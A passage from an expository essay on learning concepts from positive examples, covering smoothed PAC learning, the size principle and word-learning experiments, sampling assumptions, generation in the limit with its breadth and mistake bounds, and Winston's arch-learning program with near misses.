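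"Learning" here means that predictions become accurate. The learner never names the language, and it may always leave a small probability on a forbidden item. The learner is also an ideal, because no program can compute its predictions exactly.

Chater and Vitányi returned to identification in *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), which gives an algorithm that almost surely identifies the distribution behind a sequence of independent draws. It works for a broad class of distributions with computability restrictions. The sample must be long enough, but nobody knows in advance how long that is. For dependent sequences, the algorithm finds a process for which the sequence is typical, and there may be several. For example, a sequence typical of safe operators is also typical of a process that tosses a coin once and then produces either safe runs forever or unsafe ones forever, although only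 the second process can produce unsafe runs.

### A reference distribution for finite samples

A PAC learner can manage with much less than a full description of the distribution, as Lee and colleagues show. Let D* be the distribution of all runs, safe and unsafe, and let D be a reference distribution. Their smoothness condition is that for every measurable set S of items,

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

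where σ is above 0 and at most 1, and q is at least 1. The learner must know σ and q and be able to draw unlabeled items from D, but it needs no formula for either distribution. With q = 1 and σ = 1/2, no set of settings is more than twice as common in practice as in the reference. This holds, for instance, if half the reference draws come from D* itself and the other half from anywhere at all.

Under this condition, for a class of finite VC dimension v and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

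(v + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

safe examples and the same number of reference draws are enough. For an error of 0.1 with σ = 1/2, dividing by the denominator means multiplying by 400 when q = 1 and by 160,000 when q = 2, so a loose condition is expensive.

A concept that allows everything may fit the safe examples, so fitting them is not enough. Lee and colleagues instead use a procedure they call Pessimistic-ERM, which repeatedly solves a constrained optimization problem. In a simplified version, the learner looks for a concept that contains all the safe examples but leaves out a noticeable share of the reference draws that its current guess allows. It then shrinks the guess to its overlap with that concept and looks again. Each round removes at least a fixed share of the reference, so eventually the learner finds no such concept. The true concept also contains all the safe examples, so it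 cannot leave out much of what the final guess allows. The guess therefore wrongly allows only a small share of D and, by the smoothness condition, only a small share of D*. The result may lie outside the class, and Lee and colleagues show that proper learning is impossible in general even with the smoothness condition.

Without smoothness, even classes as simple as halfspaces in the plane are unlearnable, including when the learner knows that at least a fixed share of runs are safe. The adversary of the previous section forbade one of 1,000 settings and had operators choose it half the time. If the reference spreads its draws evenly over those settings, the condition with q = 1 and σ = 1/2 rules out this adversary by limiting each setting to 1 run in 500. The learner may then never discover which setting is forbidden, but it still meets the PAC standard because a mistake about that setting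 affects so few runs.

### When no concept fits exactly

Real examples may not match any concept in the class. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju allow any distribution of examples and score a guess by the probability that a random example falls outside it. Under what they call weak identification, the learner tries to bring this probability down to its infimum over the class. If some concept attains the infimum, the learner's expected excess error can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples, for any countable class. If no concept attains it, the rate can be arbitrarily slow for some classes.

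This score does not penalize overgeneralization, so if the class includes "everything is allowed", that guess always scores perfectly. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also define minimal identification, which requires that no concept smaller than the learner's guess scores equally well. An almost exponential rate is still possible if at least one of the best concepts has a tell-tale set made up of items that the distribution produces. They also describe a class in which every concept has a tell-tale, but no deterministic learner can succeed both in all the cases where the distribution produces such a set and in all the cases where it doesn't. Angluin's 1980 condition therefore matters again once the learner has to avoid concepts that are too large.

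Minimal identification does not remove false examples either. Suppose 1 percent of the runs recorded as safe are really unsafe runs at (20,20), and the others cover the machine's true safe rectangle. The true rectangle leaves out 1 percent of the records, while a rectangle extended to (20,20) includes them all, so the learner should choose the larger one. More random examples only add evidence for that choice. Horning's learner can tolerate errors, but it must be given their distribution.

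### What a designer must know about the demonstrator

To treat a missing behavior as evidence that it is unsafe, a designer needs to know several facts about how the demonstrations came about:

- The demonstrator would sooner or later use every safe behavior, including those near the machine's limits that careful operators avoid.
- Each safe behavior has a known minimum frequency, or the designer knows which behaviors should be more common than others.
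- The demonstrator's habits are stable enough for frequencies to settle, and nobody has removed safe runs from the record.

A designer can badly misjudge how often safe settings occur. Suppose a designer believes that every safe setting comes up at least once in 1,000 runs. After 6,905 runs, the chance that a given safe setting is still missing should be below 0.1 percent. If operators use that setting only once in 100,000 runs, the chance is about 93 percent, and the learner will probably forbid it.

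For the smoothed result, the designer instead needs a source of reference settings and a bound on how much more often any group of settings will occur in use than in that source. Nobody has to run the reference settings, so the source can safely include dangerous ones. But the bound has to hold for the unsafe settings that people will try, and safe demonstrations cannot confirm that it does.

Horning doubted that people constructing samples would repeat each case in proportion to its probability. He expected them to give the common cases first and avoid repeating them. He conjectured that a modified version of his procedure would still converge on such samples, but did not prove it.

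## The size principle and the weight of what never appears

Most results about random samples describe what happens in the long run. A learner can also draw conclusions from a handful of examples if it assumes strong sampling, meaning that each example is drawn at random from the target, with every item equally likely.

If a concept contains s items, each of them has probability 1/s of being the next example. The probability of a particular sequence of n examples is therefore

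1/s^n

if the concept contains them all, and zero otherwise. When two concepts of sizes s and t both fit, the examples favor the first over the second by (t/s)^n to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among concepts that fit, the smaller ones gain weight exponentially as examples come in. Horning's smaller language overtook the larger one for much the same reason.

The machine's three safe runs at (7,5), (9,8) and (14,10) are consistent with the 48-setting rectangle around them, the true rectangle of 80 settings, and the rectangle of all 400. They favor the 48-setting rectangle over the rectangle of all 400 by (400/48)^3, or about 579 to 1, but over the true rectangle by only 4.6 to 1. If seven more runs fall inside the 48-setting rectangle, the ratio over the true rectangle rises to about 165 to 1. Ten random runs from the true rectangle would all fall inside the 48-setting rectangle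 about once in 165 times.

The seven extra runs don't rule out any rectangle that was still possible after the first three. The learner's opinion changes only because nothing has appeared outside the block.

### From graded guesses to the smallest concept

The learner can weigh all the concepts instead of committing to one. It scores each concept as Horning's learner did and then rescales the scores to add up to 1, which is Bayes' rule. The probability that a new setting is safe is the sum of the rescaled scores of all the concepts that contain it.

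The table shows these probabilities for settings with a pressure between 5 and 10, when all the runs lie in the 48-setting block and all 44,100 rectangles have the same prior.

| Temperature | After 3 runs | After 10 runs | After 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 16 | 52% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

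The smallest rectangle is the most probable throughout, but after three runs its probability is only 0.9 percent, because 2,694 others share the rest. It rises to 26 percent after ten runs and 92 percent after thirty. By then the learner behaves almost as if it followed the subset principle. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) regard the subset principle as sound statistics when examples are plentiful, and the size principle as its extension to learners who have seen only a few.

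The size principle can also rank concepts when neither contains the other. If the safe settings may form up to two rectangles, the subset principle permits either the set of 13 settings or the set of 19. After the first three runs, the size principle favors the smaller set by about 3 to 1.

Examples close together are stronger evidence of a limit than examples that are spread out. Three runs that span eight temperatures make a range of exactly eight only 1.4 times as probable as a range of nine. If they spanned two, a range of two would be 3.4 times as probable as a range of three. The learner therefore generalizes further in directions where the examples already vary.

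### What size cannot settle

Removing two untried settings from the 48-setting rectangle gives a smaller concept, which the size principle favors over the rectangle by about 1.5 to 1 after ten runs. A sensible learner gives such odd shapes a very low prior, so it ignores this concept. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, if a learner gives every possible set of settings the same prior, the most probable concept is always the set it has already seen. Its best guess then never goes beyond its examples. Designers who rely on the size principle still have to say which concepts are plausible, much as those who restrict the class of concepts do.

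The principle also works slowly when concepts are nearly the same size. In the class where at most one of 400 settings is forbidden, the sizes are 400 and 399. After 1,000 random runs, the results are about 12 times as likely if a particular missing setting is forbidden as if everything is allowed. But about 33 settings will typically be missing even if everything is allowed, so the learner can't tell which one to suspect. After 4,000 runs the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and allowed settings are seldom still missing. If the list of settings is endless, they can't all be equally likely to be drawn, so the principle does not apply in this form.

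### Words taught with one or three examples

People learning new words seem to reason in a similar way. Lewis and Frank (2018) give the example of someone who hears several peppers called *cabai*, all of them chili peppers. If the word meant any pepper, it would be odd that no bell pepper had come up, so the learner may suspect that *cabai* means only chilis.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with 22 adults and photographs of 45 animals, vegetables and vehicles. They taught each participant made-up words such as "fep", using either one example or three, and asked which of 24 other objects were also feps. After seeing a Dalmatian, for example, participants could extend the word to objects of the same narrow kind (other Dalmatians), the same everyday kind (other dogs) or the same broad group (other animals).

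After one example, such as a single Dalmatian, the adults chose 96 percent of the objects of the same narrow kind, 76 percent of those that matched only in everyday kind and 9 percent of those that matched only in broad group. After three examples of one narrow kind, the figures were 95, 16 and 1 percent. Three Dalmatians fit the same categories as one, so the extra examples ruled nothing out, yet most adults stopped extending the word to other dogs. When the examples were three different dogs, the share of other dogs chosen rose to 91 percent.

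Xu and Tenenbaum then tested 36 children aged three and a half to five with real toys. One group saw a single toy and heard its name three times, while the other saw three nearly identical toys and heard the name once for each. The first group extended the word to 40 percent of the toys that shared only an everyday category with what they had seen, and the second group to 6 percent. Both groups heard the word equally often, so the children were apparently counting separate objects. A learner that tracked only how often the word accompanied dog-like features would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

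A model that combined the size principle with averaging over concepts matched the adults' average choices with a correlation of 0.99. To get this fit, Xu and Tenenbaum had to raise the starting probability of everyday categories such as "dog" to ten times what the model's general rule gave. The model fit the children's choices about as well without this adjustment. When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle, the model no longer narrowed its guesses after three similar examples. The subset principle handled three examples well but was far too narrow after one.

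Other experiments fit the theory less well. In the Bayesian account, a child who knows more about the narrow categories should be more struck by the coincidence and so generalize more narrowly. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) found instead that children who knew more about the categories generalized more broadly (*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*). Some researchers have also found that the narrowing disappears when learners see the examples one after another instead of side by side, which the size principle alone does not predict. Memory and attention may therefore explain part of what looks like statistical reasoning.

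### Examples chosen without regard to the concept

The size principle depends on strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone chooses an item without regard to the concept, and the learner then finds out whether it belongs. The chance of choosing that item is the same whatever the concept is, so a positive example rules out the concepts that omit it and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

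Suppose a manager tells operators to use only temperatures 7 to 14 and pressures 5 to 10, because those settings save power. Every run will fall in that 48-setting block, even if the safe region extends much further. After thirty runs, a learner that assumes strong sampling gives temperature 15 a 3 percent chance of being safe, because it treats the lack of runs above 14 as evidence that higher temperatures are unsafe. The correct figure is 86 percent, because six of the seven possible upper limits allow temperature 15. More runs don't change that figure, since the manager's rule keeps them at or below 14 wherever the safe region ends.

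This mistake makes the learner overcautious if the safe settings form one rectangle. In the class of up to two rectangles, it can also make the learner allow unsafe settings. Suppose the operators repeat the first three runs out of habit until there are twelve. The size principle now favors the set of 13 settings over the set of 19 by about 95 to 1. If the 19 are the safe ones, 10 of the 13 settings the learner is now confident about are unsafe.

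Someone can choose settings blindly and still produce a strong sample. If an inspector tries settings at random from all 400 and records only the safe runs, every safe setting is equally likely to appear in the record. To interpret the record, the learner has to know both how the inspector chose the settings and which runs the inspector recorded.

A learner needs much less of such knowledge to use a negative example. Xu and Tenenbaum's model gives zero probability to any concept that includes one. An unsafe run therefore rules out the same rectangles whether the operator picked its setting at random, by habit or on purpose.

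### Who picks the examples

In a companion study, also from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people consider how the examples were chosen. The objects were unfamiliar and computer-drawn, with narrow kinds nested within broader ones. In one condition, a teacher pointed to three objects of the same narrow kind and named each one. In the other, the teacher named one object and asked the learner to find two more, offering a sticker for getting both right. To earn the sticker, learners picked objects very like the first, so both groups ended up with three similar examples.

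Only the teacher knew what the word meant, so only the teacher's choices could be a sample from the concept. As strong and weak sampling predict, adults and preschool children who had learned from the teacher mostly applied the word only to the narrow kind, while those who had picked the examples themselves applied it more widely.

The study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults, four times online and once in person. They recruited 1,185 people and analyzed the answers of 803. The people they excluded included those whose answers fit neither the narrow nor the broader meaning. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

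| Study | People recruited | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, adults | 14 | 1.49 |
| Original, children | 24 | 1.21 |
| Repeat 1, online | 294 | 0.17 |
| Repeat 2, online, with a picture of the teacher | 150 | 0.33 |
| Repeat 3, in person | 41 | 0.45 |
| Repeat 4, online, with more uniform objects | 200 | 0.59 |
| Repeat 5, same as repeat 4 | 500 | 0.71 |

All five repeats found an effect in the same direction as the original, but only the last two were statistically significant. Pooling all seven studies gives an effect of 0.53, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.78. People seem to take account of who picked the examples, but the effect is only about a third as large as in the original study with adults. The more uniform objects may have helped, though Lewis and Frank warn against explaining the differences between repeats, since the last two used the same procedure and still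 differed by 0.12.

Even infants seem to generalize according to how someone drew a sample as well as what is in it, as Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) report in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that adults did not follow the size principle consistently even when he made strong sampling explicit, though they followed it more often than when he did not.

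### Between strong and weak sampling

Real examples often fall somewhere between the two assumptions. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) describes someone learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are Victoria Bitter and the third is Tooheys New, all at 4.6 percent alcohol, and the fourth is Coopers Pale Ale, at 4.5 percent. Under strong sampling, this is good evidence that all beers contain between 4 and 5 percent alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places. A careful drinker might count the four beers as only one or two independent examples, and would be less surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent.

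Their model gives each example a probability θ of being strongly sampled and 1 − θ of being weakly sampled. If there are N possible items and a concept contains s of them, the probability of seeing a particular item in the concept is

(1 − θ)/N + θ/s.

This is strong sampling when θ = 1 and weak sampling when θ = 0. N is 400 for the machine. The table shows how strongly ten runs inside the 48-setting block favor that block over the true rectangle.

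| θ | Ratio in favor of the 48 settings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 165 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 83 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 |

Navarro and colleagues suggest treating the mixture as a smaller number of independent examples, so that with θ = 0.5 ten runs would count as five. But five runs would give a ratio of only about 13 to 1, well below the formula's 83 to 1. The formula assumes that weakly sampled runs are drawn from all 400 settings, so if the safe region is the 48-setting block, a run inside it has an 89 percent chance of being strongly sampled. That assumption suits an inspector who tries settings at random, but not operators who stay in one block out of habit, so for them discounting the number of runs is safer.

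In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues asked people to generalize along a single dimension and found the value of θ that best fit each person's answers. Most people's answers fit some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture varied widely from person to person and also changed with the pattern of the examples.

Two engineers who watch the same ten runs could therefore reasonably disagree about temperature 15. To choose θ, a designer needs information beyond the runs, such as the operators' instructions.

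## Generation in the limit and the view that a learner need only produce good examples

Designers who don't know how the examples came about can instead ask less of the learner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's adversary and give the learner no feedback. But their standard, generation in the limit, only requires the learner to output one new item after each example and to make only finitely many mistakes.

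Their main theorem is that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, whichever language is the target and whatever text the adversary chooses. The theorem covers the class of all infinite regular languages and the class of all infinite context-free languages, and no learner can identify either class from text.

One of their examples is a class of number sequences. Each language consists of the whole numbers reached from some starting number by going up in equal steps, and some languages also continue downward without end. An adversary can defeat any learner that tries to identify the language. It reveals ever lower numbers, so the learner keeps changing its guess about where the sequence starts. But a learner that has seen 4 and 10 knows that the step size divides 6, so 16, 22, 28 and so on must belong to the target. It can output these forever without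 knowing the step size or whether the sequence has a start.

That learner draws its outputs from the closure, which is infinite after two examples. In the class where at most one of infinitely many settings is forbidden, the closure always contains only the examples. So a learner for that class has to output settings that might be forbidden, and still eventually stop making errors.

### The algorithm

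The learner has a list of concepts L1, L2, L3, and so on. A concept is consistent if it contains every example so far. A consistent concept is critical if it is a subset of every consistent concept earlier on the list. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t concepts, finds the last critical one, and outputs the first item in it that is not among the examples.

In the class with at most one forbidden setting, let L1 allow every setting, L2 every setting except 1, L3 every setting except 2, and so on. Suppose setting 3 is forbidden and the text begins 5, 4, 1, 2, 6.

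| Step | New example | Last critical concept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | everything is allowed | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | all except 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | all except 2 | 3 (forbidden) |
| 4 | 2 | all except 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | all except 3 | 7 |

From step 4 on, the learner always uses "all except 3". Later concepts such as "all except 8" may fit the examples, but they do not lie inside "all except 3", so they are not critical. If every setting were allowed, the same five examples would produce the same five outputs, all valid. Setting 3 would eventually appear, and the learner would then avoid the smallest setting it had not yet seen. It would keep changing concepts forever, as a learner that cannot identify the target must, but it would never make an error.

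The general proof is nearly as short. Suppose the target first appears on the list as Lz.

- Some of the concepts before Lz may lack an item of the target. Each of those items eventually appears in the text and makes the concept that lacks it inconsistent. From then on, Lz lies inside every consistent concept before it, so it is critical.
- Any critical concept after Lz lies inside Lz, because Lz is one of the consistent concepts before it.

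Once Lz is permanently critical and the learner has seen at least z examples, the last critical concept is Lz or a subset of it, so every output belongs to the target. The learner follows a version of the subset principle that compares only finitely many concepts at a time, so it works even when no smallest concept fits the examples.

A program may be unable to determine whether one infinite language lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program therefore compares only the first m strings of each language and raises m until it finds a string to output. As m grows, a language that looked critical may turn out not to be, and the program falls back on an earlier one. This can happen at most t − 1 times at step t, so the search always ends. The program only has to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. Li and Zhang (2026) have since verified the theorem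 in *GenLimitLib* with the proof checker Lean. Proving the version that ignores computation took only about 330 lines beyond their shared definitions.

The theorem requires the collection to be countable. If the safe settings may be any infinite set, an adversary can make every output wrong by never showing a setting that the learner has already proposed. The settings it shows then form an infinite set that contains none of the learner's outputs. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that some uncountable classes fall between these two cases. For some of these classes, no learner can stop making errors, but a learner can make them so rarely that their share of all outputs tends to zero.

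### Closure dimension and the number of examples

Generation in the limit allows the time of the learner's last error to depend on both the target and the order of the examples. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) define two stronger standards. In uniform generation, the learner must make no more errors after seeing a fixed number of distinct examples, and this number must be the same for every target in the class. In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the target but not on the order of the examples.

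The closure dimension of a class is the largest number d for which some d distinct examples fit a concept in the class and have a finite closure. It is infinite if there is no largest such number. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that a class allows uniform generation exactly when its closure dimension is finite.

If d is finite, any d + 1 distinct examples have an infinite closure, and the learner can output new items from it forever. For the number sequences, d is 1, because two examples always have an infinite closure, while a single example such as 4 has only itself in its closure, since the step size could be anything. But if some examples have a finite closure, the adversary can show all of it, and the learner must then output something outside it. Some concept that fits the examples does not contain that output, and that concept may be the target.

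The class with at most one forbidden setting has infinite closure dimension. Even after a million safe runs, any new setting the learner proposes could be the forbidden one. But the class allows non-uniform generation. A learner that has seen t different settings can output the smallest unseen setting above t. If setting 50 is forbidden, all its outputs are valid once it has seen 50 different settings, in any order.

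Li, Raman and Tewari show that every countable class of infinite concepts allows non-uniform generation. The algorithm in the table does not achieve this. If the adversary withholds setting 1, the learner keeps using "all except 1" and may propose the forbidden setting 3 at any later time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved the same result independently in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. They also found that a program that can only check whether individual strings belong to languages on the list cannot always achieve non-uniform generation.

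The non-uniform guarantee has a practical advantage over Gold's model, which requires the text to include every positive example eventually. The guarantee requires only that the examples belong to the target and that new ones keep coming. For example, demonstrators who never run a machine near its limits can still teach a learner to propose safe settings, provided they show infinitely many different ones.

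### What happens to breadth

A learner can succeed at generation while covering very little of the target. If every setting is allowed, a learner that proposes only multiples of 1,024 makes no errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can lose breadth in a similar way because it moves to ever smaller critical concepts, and they asked whether this loss was necessary.

Suppose breadth means covering the whole target. At each step the learner commits to a set of items it is willing to output, and eventually this set and the examples together make up exactly the target. A second learner could then identify the target by naming the combined set, so the class must satisfy Angluin's condition. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that learners cannot in general achieve such breadth even when the examples are random draws.

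A slightly weaker requirement lets the learner leave out finitely many items. When at most one setting is forbidden, the learner's possible outputs can include every setting except the smallest one it hasn't seen. If one setting is forbidden, the learner eventually leaves out only that setting. If none is forbidden, it always leaves out one allowed setting, though not always the same one. The class therefore allows nearly complete breadth even though no learner can identify it.

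Even this is impossible for other classes. Suppose temperature and pressure both run without end, and the safe settings are either all of them or those up to some temperature limit. The adversary shows only settings at temperature 1 until the learner would output nothing hotter, which must happen eventually in case the limit is 1. The learner is then leaving out every setting at temperature 2, and there are infinitely many of these. The adversary then adds settings at temperature 2 and waits again, and so on. If it continues forever and eventually shows every setting, then all settings are safe, but the learner has left out infinitely many of them again and again.

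In a follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas give the exact condition for this weaker standard. Every concept L must have a finite subset T such that any concept in the class that contains T and is a proper subset of L lacks only finitely many items of L. This relaxes Angluin's tell-tale condition, which allows no such smaller concept at all. Charikar and Pabbaraju likewise characterize the classes that allow what they call exhaustive generation, and conclude that validity and breadth conflict in general.

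### Breadth as density

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure breadth by counting everything the learner ever outputs, instead of asking what it is willing to output at one moment. If K = {k1, k2, k3, ...} is the target, listed in a fixed order, and O is the set of all the learner's outputs, then the lower density of O in K is

lim inf as n → ∞ of |O ∩ {k1, ..., kn}| / n.

The lower density of a learner's output is roughly the share of the first n items that the learner produces, taken at its worst as n grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has density zero on some classes, but a better algorithm reaches density 1/2 for every countable class. No learner can do better in general, because the adversary reveals one item for each of the learner's outputs and can get to about half the items first, even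 if the learner knows the target. A learner that makes three outputs per example can reach 3/4. Kleinberg and Wei also proved that if the examples reveal only a part of the target with lower density α, the learner can still reach α/2.

A learner's output can have high density in the target and still leave large gaps. A learner that skipped the settings from 2^k to 2^k + k for every k would miss only 231 of the first 1,048,596 settings, but the last 21 of those would all be missing, and later gaps would be longer. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also consider the share of the target that the learner covers within every sufficiently large interval. For some countable classes, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty by this measure.

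Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, determine how much local coverage is possible. When the items lie along one line, each target has a best achievable local coverage between 0 and 1/2, and a single learner can reach it for every target in the class. When items have two or more coordinates, as the machine's settings do, the learner that covers one possible target best may have to cover another less well, and its designer must then decide which targets matter more.

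### How late the last error can be

A finite collection of concepts always has a finite closure dimension, so some fixed number of examples is enough for every concept in it. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that number can be. If several languages in the collection share a large but finite set of strings, the adversary can show those strings first, and the learner can't tell which of these languages is the target until the shared strings run out.

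For regular languages, the number of examples required can be doubly exponential in the number of languages. The construction of Arenas and colleagues yields eight languages for which 2^256 examples, about 10^77, are not enough. Doubling the collection to sixteen languages raises the figure to 2^65,536. Yet the automata that recognize these languages are small, and the limit on their size grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Pattern languages, which are among the best-behaved classes for identification, can still require exponentially many examples.

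No algorithm can always compute how many examples are enough, even when there are only two context-free grammars. Given any computer program, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars that have exactly 2^t strings in common if the program halts after t steps. An algorithm that could always compute how many examples were enough for two grammars would therefore also give an upper bound on how long the program could run before halting. Simulating the program for that long would show whether it ever halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

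A learner can make its last error late and still make few errors. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) consider two languages that share a finite number of strings, say a million. A learner that outputs shared strings makes no error until they run out. It then has to choose between the languages, and the adversary can make that choice wrong, but the learner won't make a second error.

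For N candidate languages, one algorithm makes at most log₂ N errors. Each language starts with weight 1. The learner outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner drops every language that lacks it and doubles the weight of each remaining language that lacks the learner's output.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose its own output over the example that then appeared, so the languages containing the output but not the example weighed at least as much as those containing the example but not the output. The first group drops out, so the second group's weight can double without raising the total. The target's weight doubles at every error and can never exceed the total of N, which limits the number of errors. With 1,000 candidates the learner makes at most nine errors. With the eight regular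 languages above, it makes at most three, though the last of them may come after more than 2^256 examples. For finite collections, the same algorithm also gives the earliest possible guarantee of when the last error occurs.

With an infinite list, a variant of this algorithm makes at most about 3 log₂ i + 0.7 errors when the target is the i-th language, or about 30 for the thousandth language. But Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold prove that for some lists, a learner that meets the best known limits on the time of its last error must make a number of errors that grows in proportion to i.

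An operator who does not know the target cannot use a limit that depends on it. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) therefore asks how many errors a learner may have made by a given time T, in the worst case over every target that fits the examples so far. Its most discouraging example is the class in which any finite set of settings may be forbidden. The class is countable, so a learner can generate from it in the limit. But at any time T, every setting the learner has proposed may be forbidden, as long as none of them has appeared among the examples of safe runs.

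They also describe a class with the opposite behavior. The settings come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each block may contain at most one forbidden setting. No learner can generate from this class in the limit, because it eventually uses up every block it starts, and the next may contain another forbidden setting. But a learner that knows it will run for a thousand steps can choose one large enough block, never repeat a proposal, and make at most one error. A learner that does not know how long it will run can still make its share of errors tend to zero. An operator with a fixed job might reasonably prefer this class, even though it fails Kleinberg and Mullainathan's standard.

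### Staying inside a region without knowing its edge

A system that learns from safe demonstrations may not need to know everything that is safe. If it can choose its own actions, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that it can eventually choose only safe ones, even when no learner could identify the full set of safe actions. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also require their learner to avoid producing anything from a harmful language.

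The learner gets no signal when its errors have stopped. In the worked example, it proposed the forbidden setting at step 3 just as it proposed valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm cannot determine when it has reached the point after which all its outputs are valid. An operator who wants to switch the machine on only after the errors stop therefore cannot tell when to do so, unless something other than the examples can detect invalid outputs. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this possibility.

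The exception is a class whose closure dimension is finite and known. The operator can then count distinct safe runs and know when the learner has seen enough. More generally, a cautious learner could propose only settings from the closure and otherwise do nothing. For the number sequences, it would have to wait for two examples. In the class with at most one forbidden setting, it would never propose anything, whereas a bolder learner would make at most one error, provided it never repeated a proposal. Whether the bolder learner is acceptable depends on how much harm a single error does, which the theory of generation does not cover.

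The learner's freedom to choose its outputs also matters. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a version in which a user supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it. They prove that this remains possible in the limit for every countable collection, if each beginning has arbitrarily long valid completions in every language in the collection. But no fixed number of examples is enough, even with two languages. In their example, both languages contain every string that starts with a, but one contains only the odd-length strings that start with b and the other only the even-length ones. A learner that has seen only strings starting with a can produce more of them forever, but it has to guess if a user asks for a string that starts with b.

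In a full text, a string starting with b eventually appears and resolves the question, but careful demonstrators may never provide a comparable example. A robot trained by operators who stay at moderate temperatures can learn to propose safe settings of its own. If someone then orders it to work at a high temperature, it may be unable to determine which pressures are safe there, however many of these demonstrations it is given.

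## Near misses, teaching sets and the view that a few chosen negatives suffice

A teacher who knows which settings are safe could show the robot whether high temperatures are safe with one or two well-chosen runs. Gold's adversary picks the least helpful examples, and a random sample is drawn without regard to what the learner still needs to know. If a teacher picks examples to help the learner, a few negatives may be enough, and for many classes the exact number can be calculated.

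### A program that learned what an arch is

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. In *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985) call it perhaps the most famous program of its kind.

The program turns each scene into a network of objects and the relations between them, such as "this block supports that one". It can recognize contact, support and relative position from the start. Because the network records relations and not measurements, two arches that look quite different can have the same network. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, follow the program through four scenes:

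1. Two upright bricks stand apart and hold up a third. The teacher calls this an arch, and the program stores the network under that name.
2. The blocks are the same, but the uprights touch. The program compares the scene with every concept in its memory, finds that "arch" fits best, and describes the difference. The teacher says that this is not an arch, so the program adds a condition that the uprights must not touch.
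3. The uprights no longer support the top block. The teacher again says that this is not an arch, and the program adds a condition that they must support it.
4. A wedge replaces the top brick, and the teacher says that this is an arch. The program has to loosen its description, so it looks for the smallest category in its memory that includes both bricks and wedges, and finds "prism".

The program now describes an arch as two upright blocks that do not touch and that support a prism.

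The gap between the uprights was one of many facts about the first scene. A hundred more arches with the gap would not have settled whether an arch needs one. Positive examples can always remove a condition, as when an arch with a wedge on top showed that the top need not be a brick, but it took a negative example to show that the gap was essential.

Changing "brick" to "prism" carries the usual risk of generalizing from positive examples. The program could instead have invented the category "brick or wedge", which Minsky and Papert consider too conservative. But if that was the right category, the program's definition is now too broad, and more examples of arches will not reveal the mistake.

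### Why one difference at a time matters

The second and third scenes are near misses, negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single relevant respect. If the teacher had instead shown a scene in which the uprights touched and the third block lay on the ground, the program could not have told whether the contact, the lack of support or both disqualified the scene. If the blocks had also been a new color, the program would have had to consider color too.

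The same is true of the machine whose safe temperatures are 6 to 15 and safe pressures 4 to 11. A learner can't tell which limit was broken from an unsafe run with both dials out of range. No number of such runs can rule out the rectangle with temperatures 6 to 16 and pressures 4 to 11, because none of them falls inside it. To rule it out, the teacher has to show an unsafe setting at temperature 16 with a safe pressure, such as (16,8).

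A learner can learn something definite from a single near miss. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* contrasts this with learning from 10,000 trials. The contrast is fair up to a point, but much of the work lies in choosing the example, which the teacher has already done.

### Dependence on the teacher

Minsky and Papert were enthusiastic about the program but acknowledged that its result depends on which examples the teacher chooses, the order of those examples, and the concepts the program already has. The wrong order could put it "irreparably off the track", and it might then have to start again from an earlier stage. The program also needs to know which differences matter. In building with blocks, support and contact should count for more than color, but another subject would need different priorities.

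They also imagine a child who learns the same concept without a teacher, by building obstacles for a toy car. The car can't pass if the uprights touch, so the child discovers the near miss by playing. But the child needs some idea of why an attempt failed, and probably far more than four attempts.

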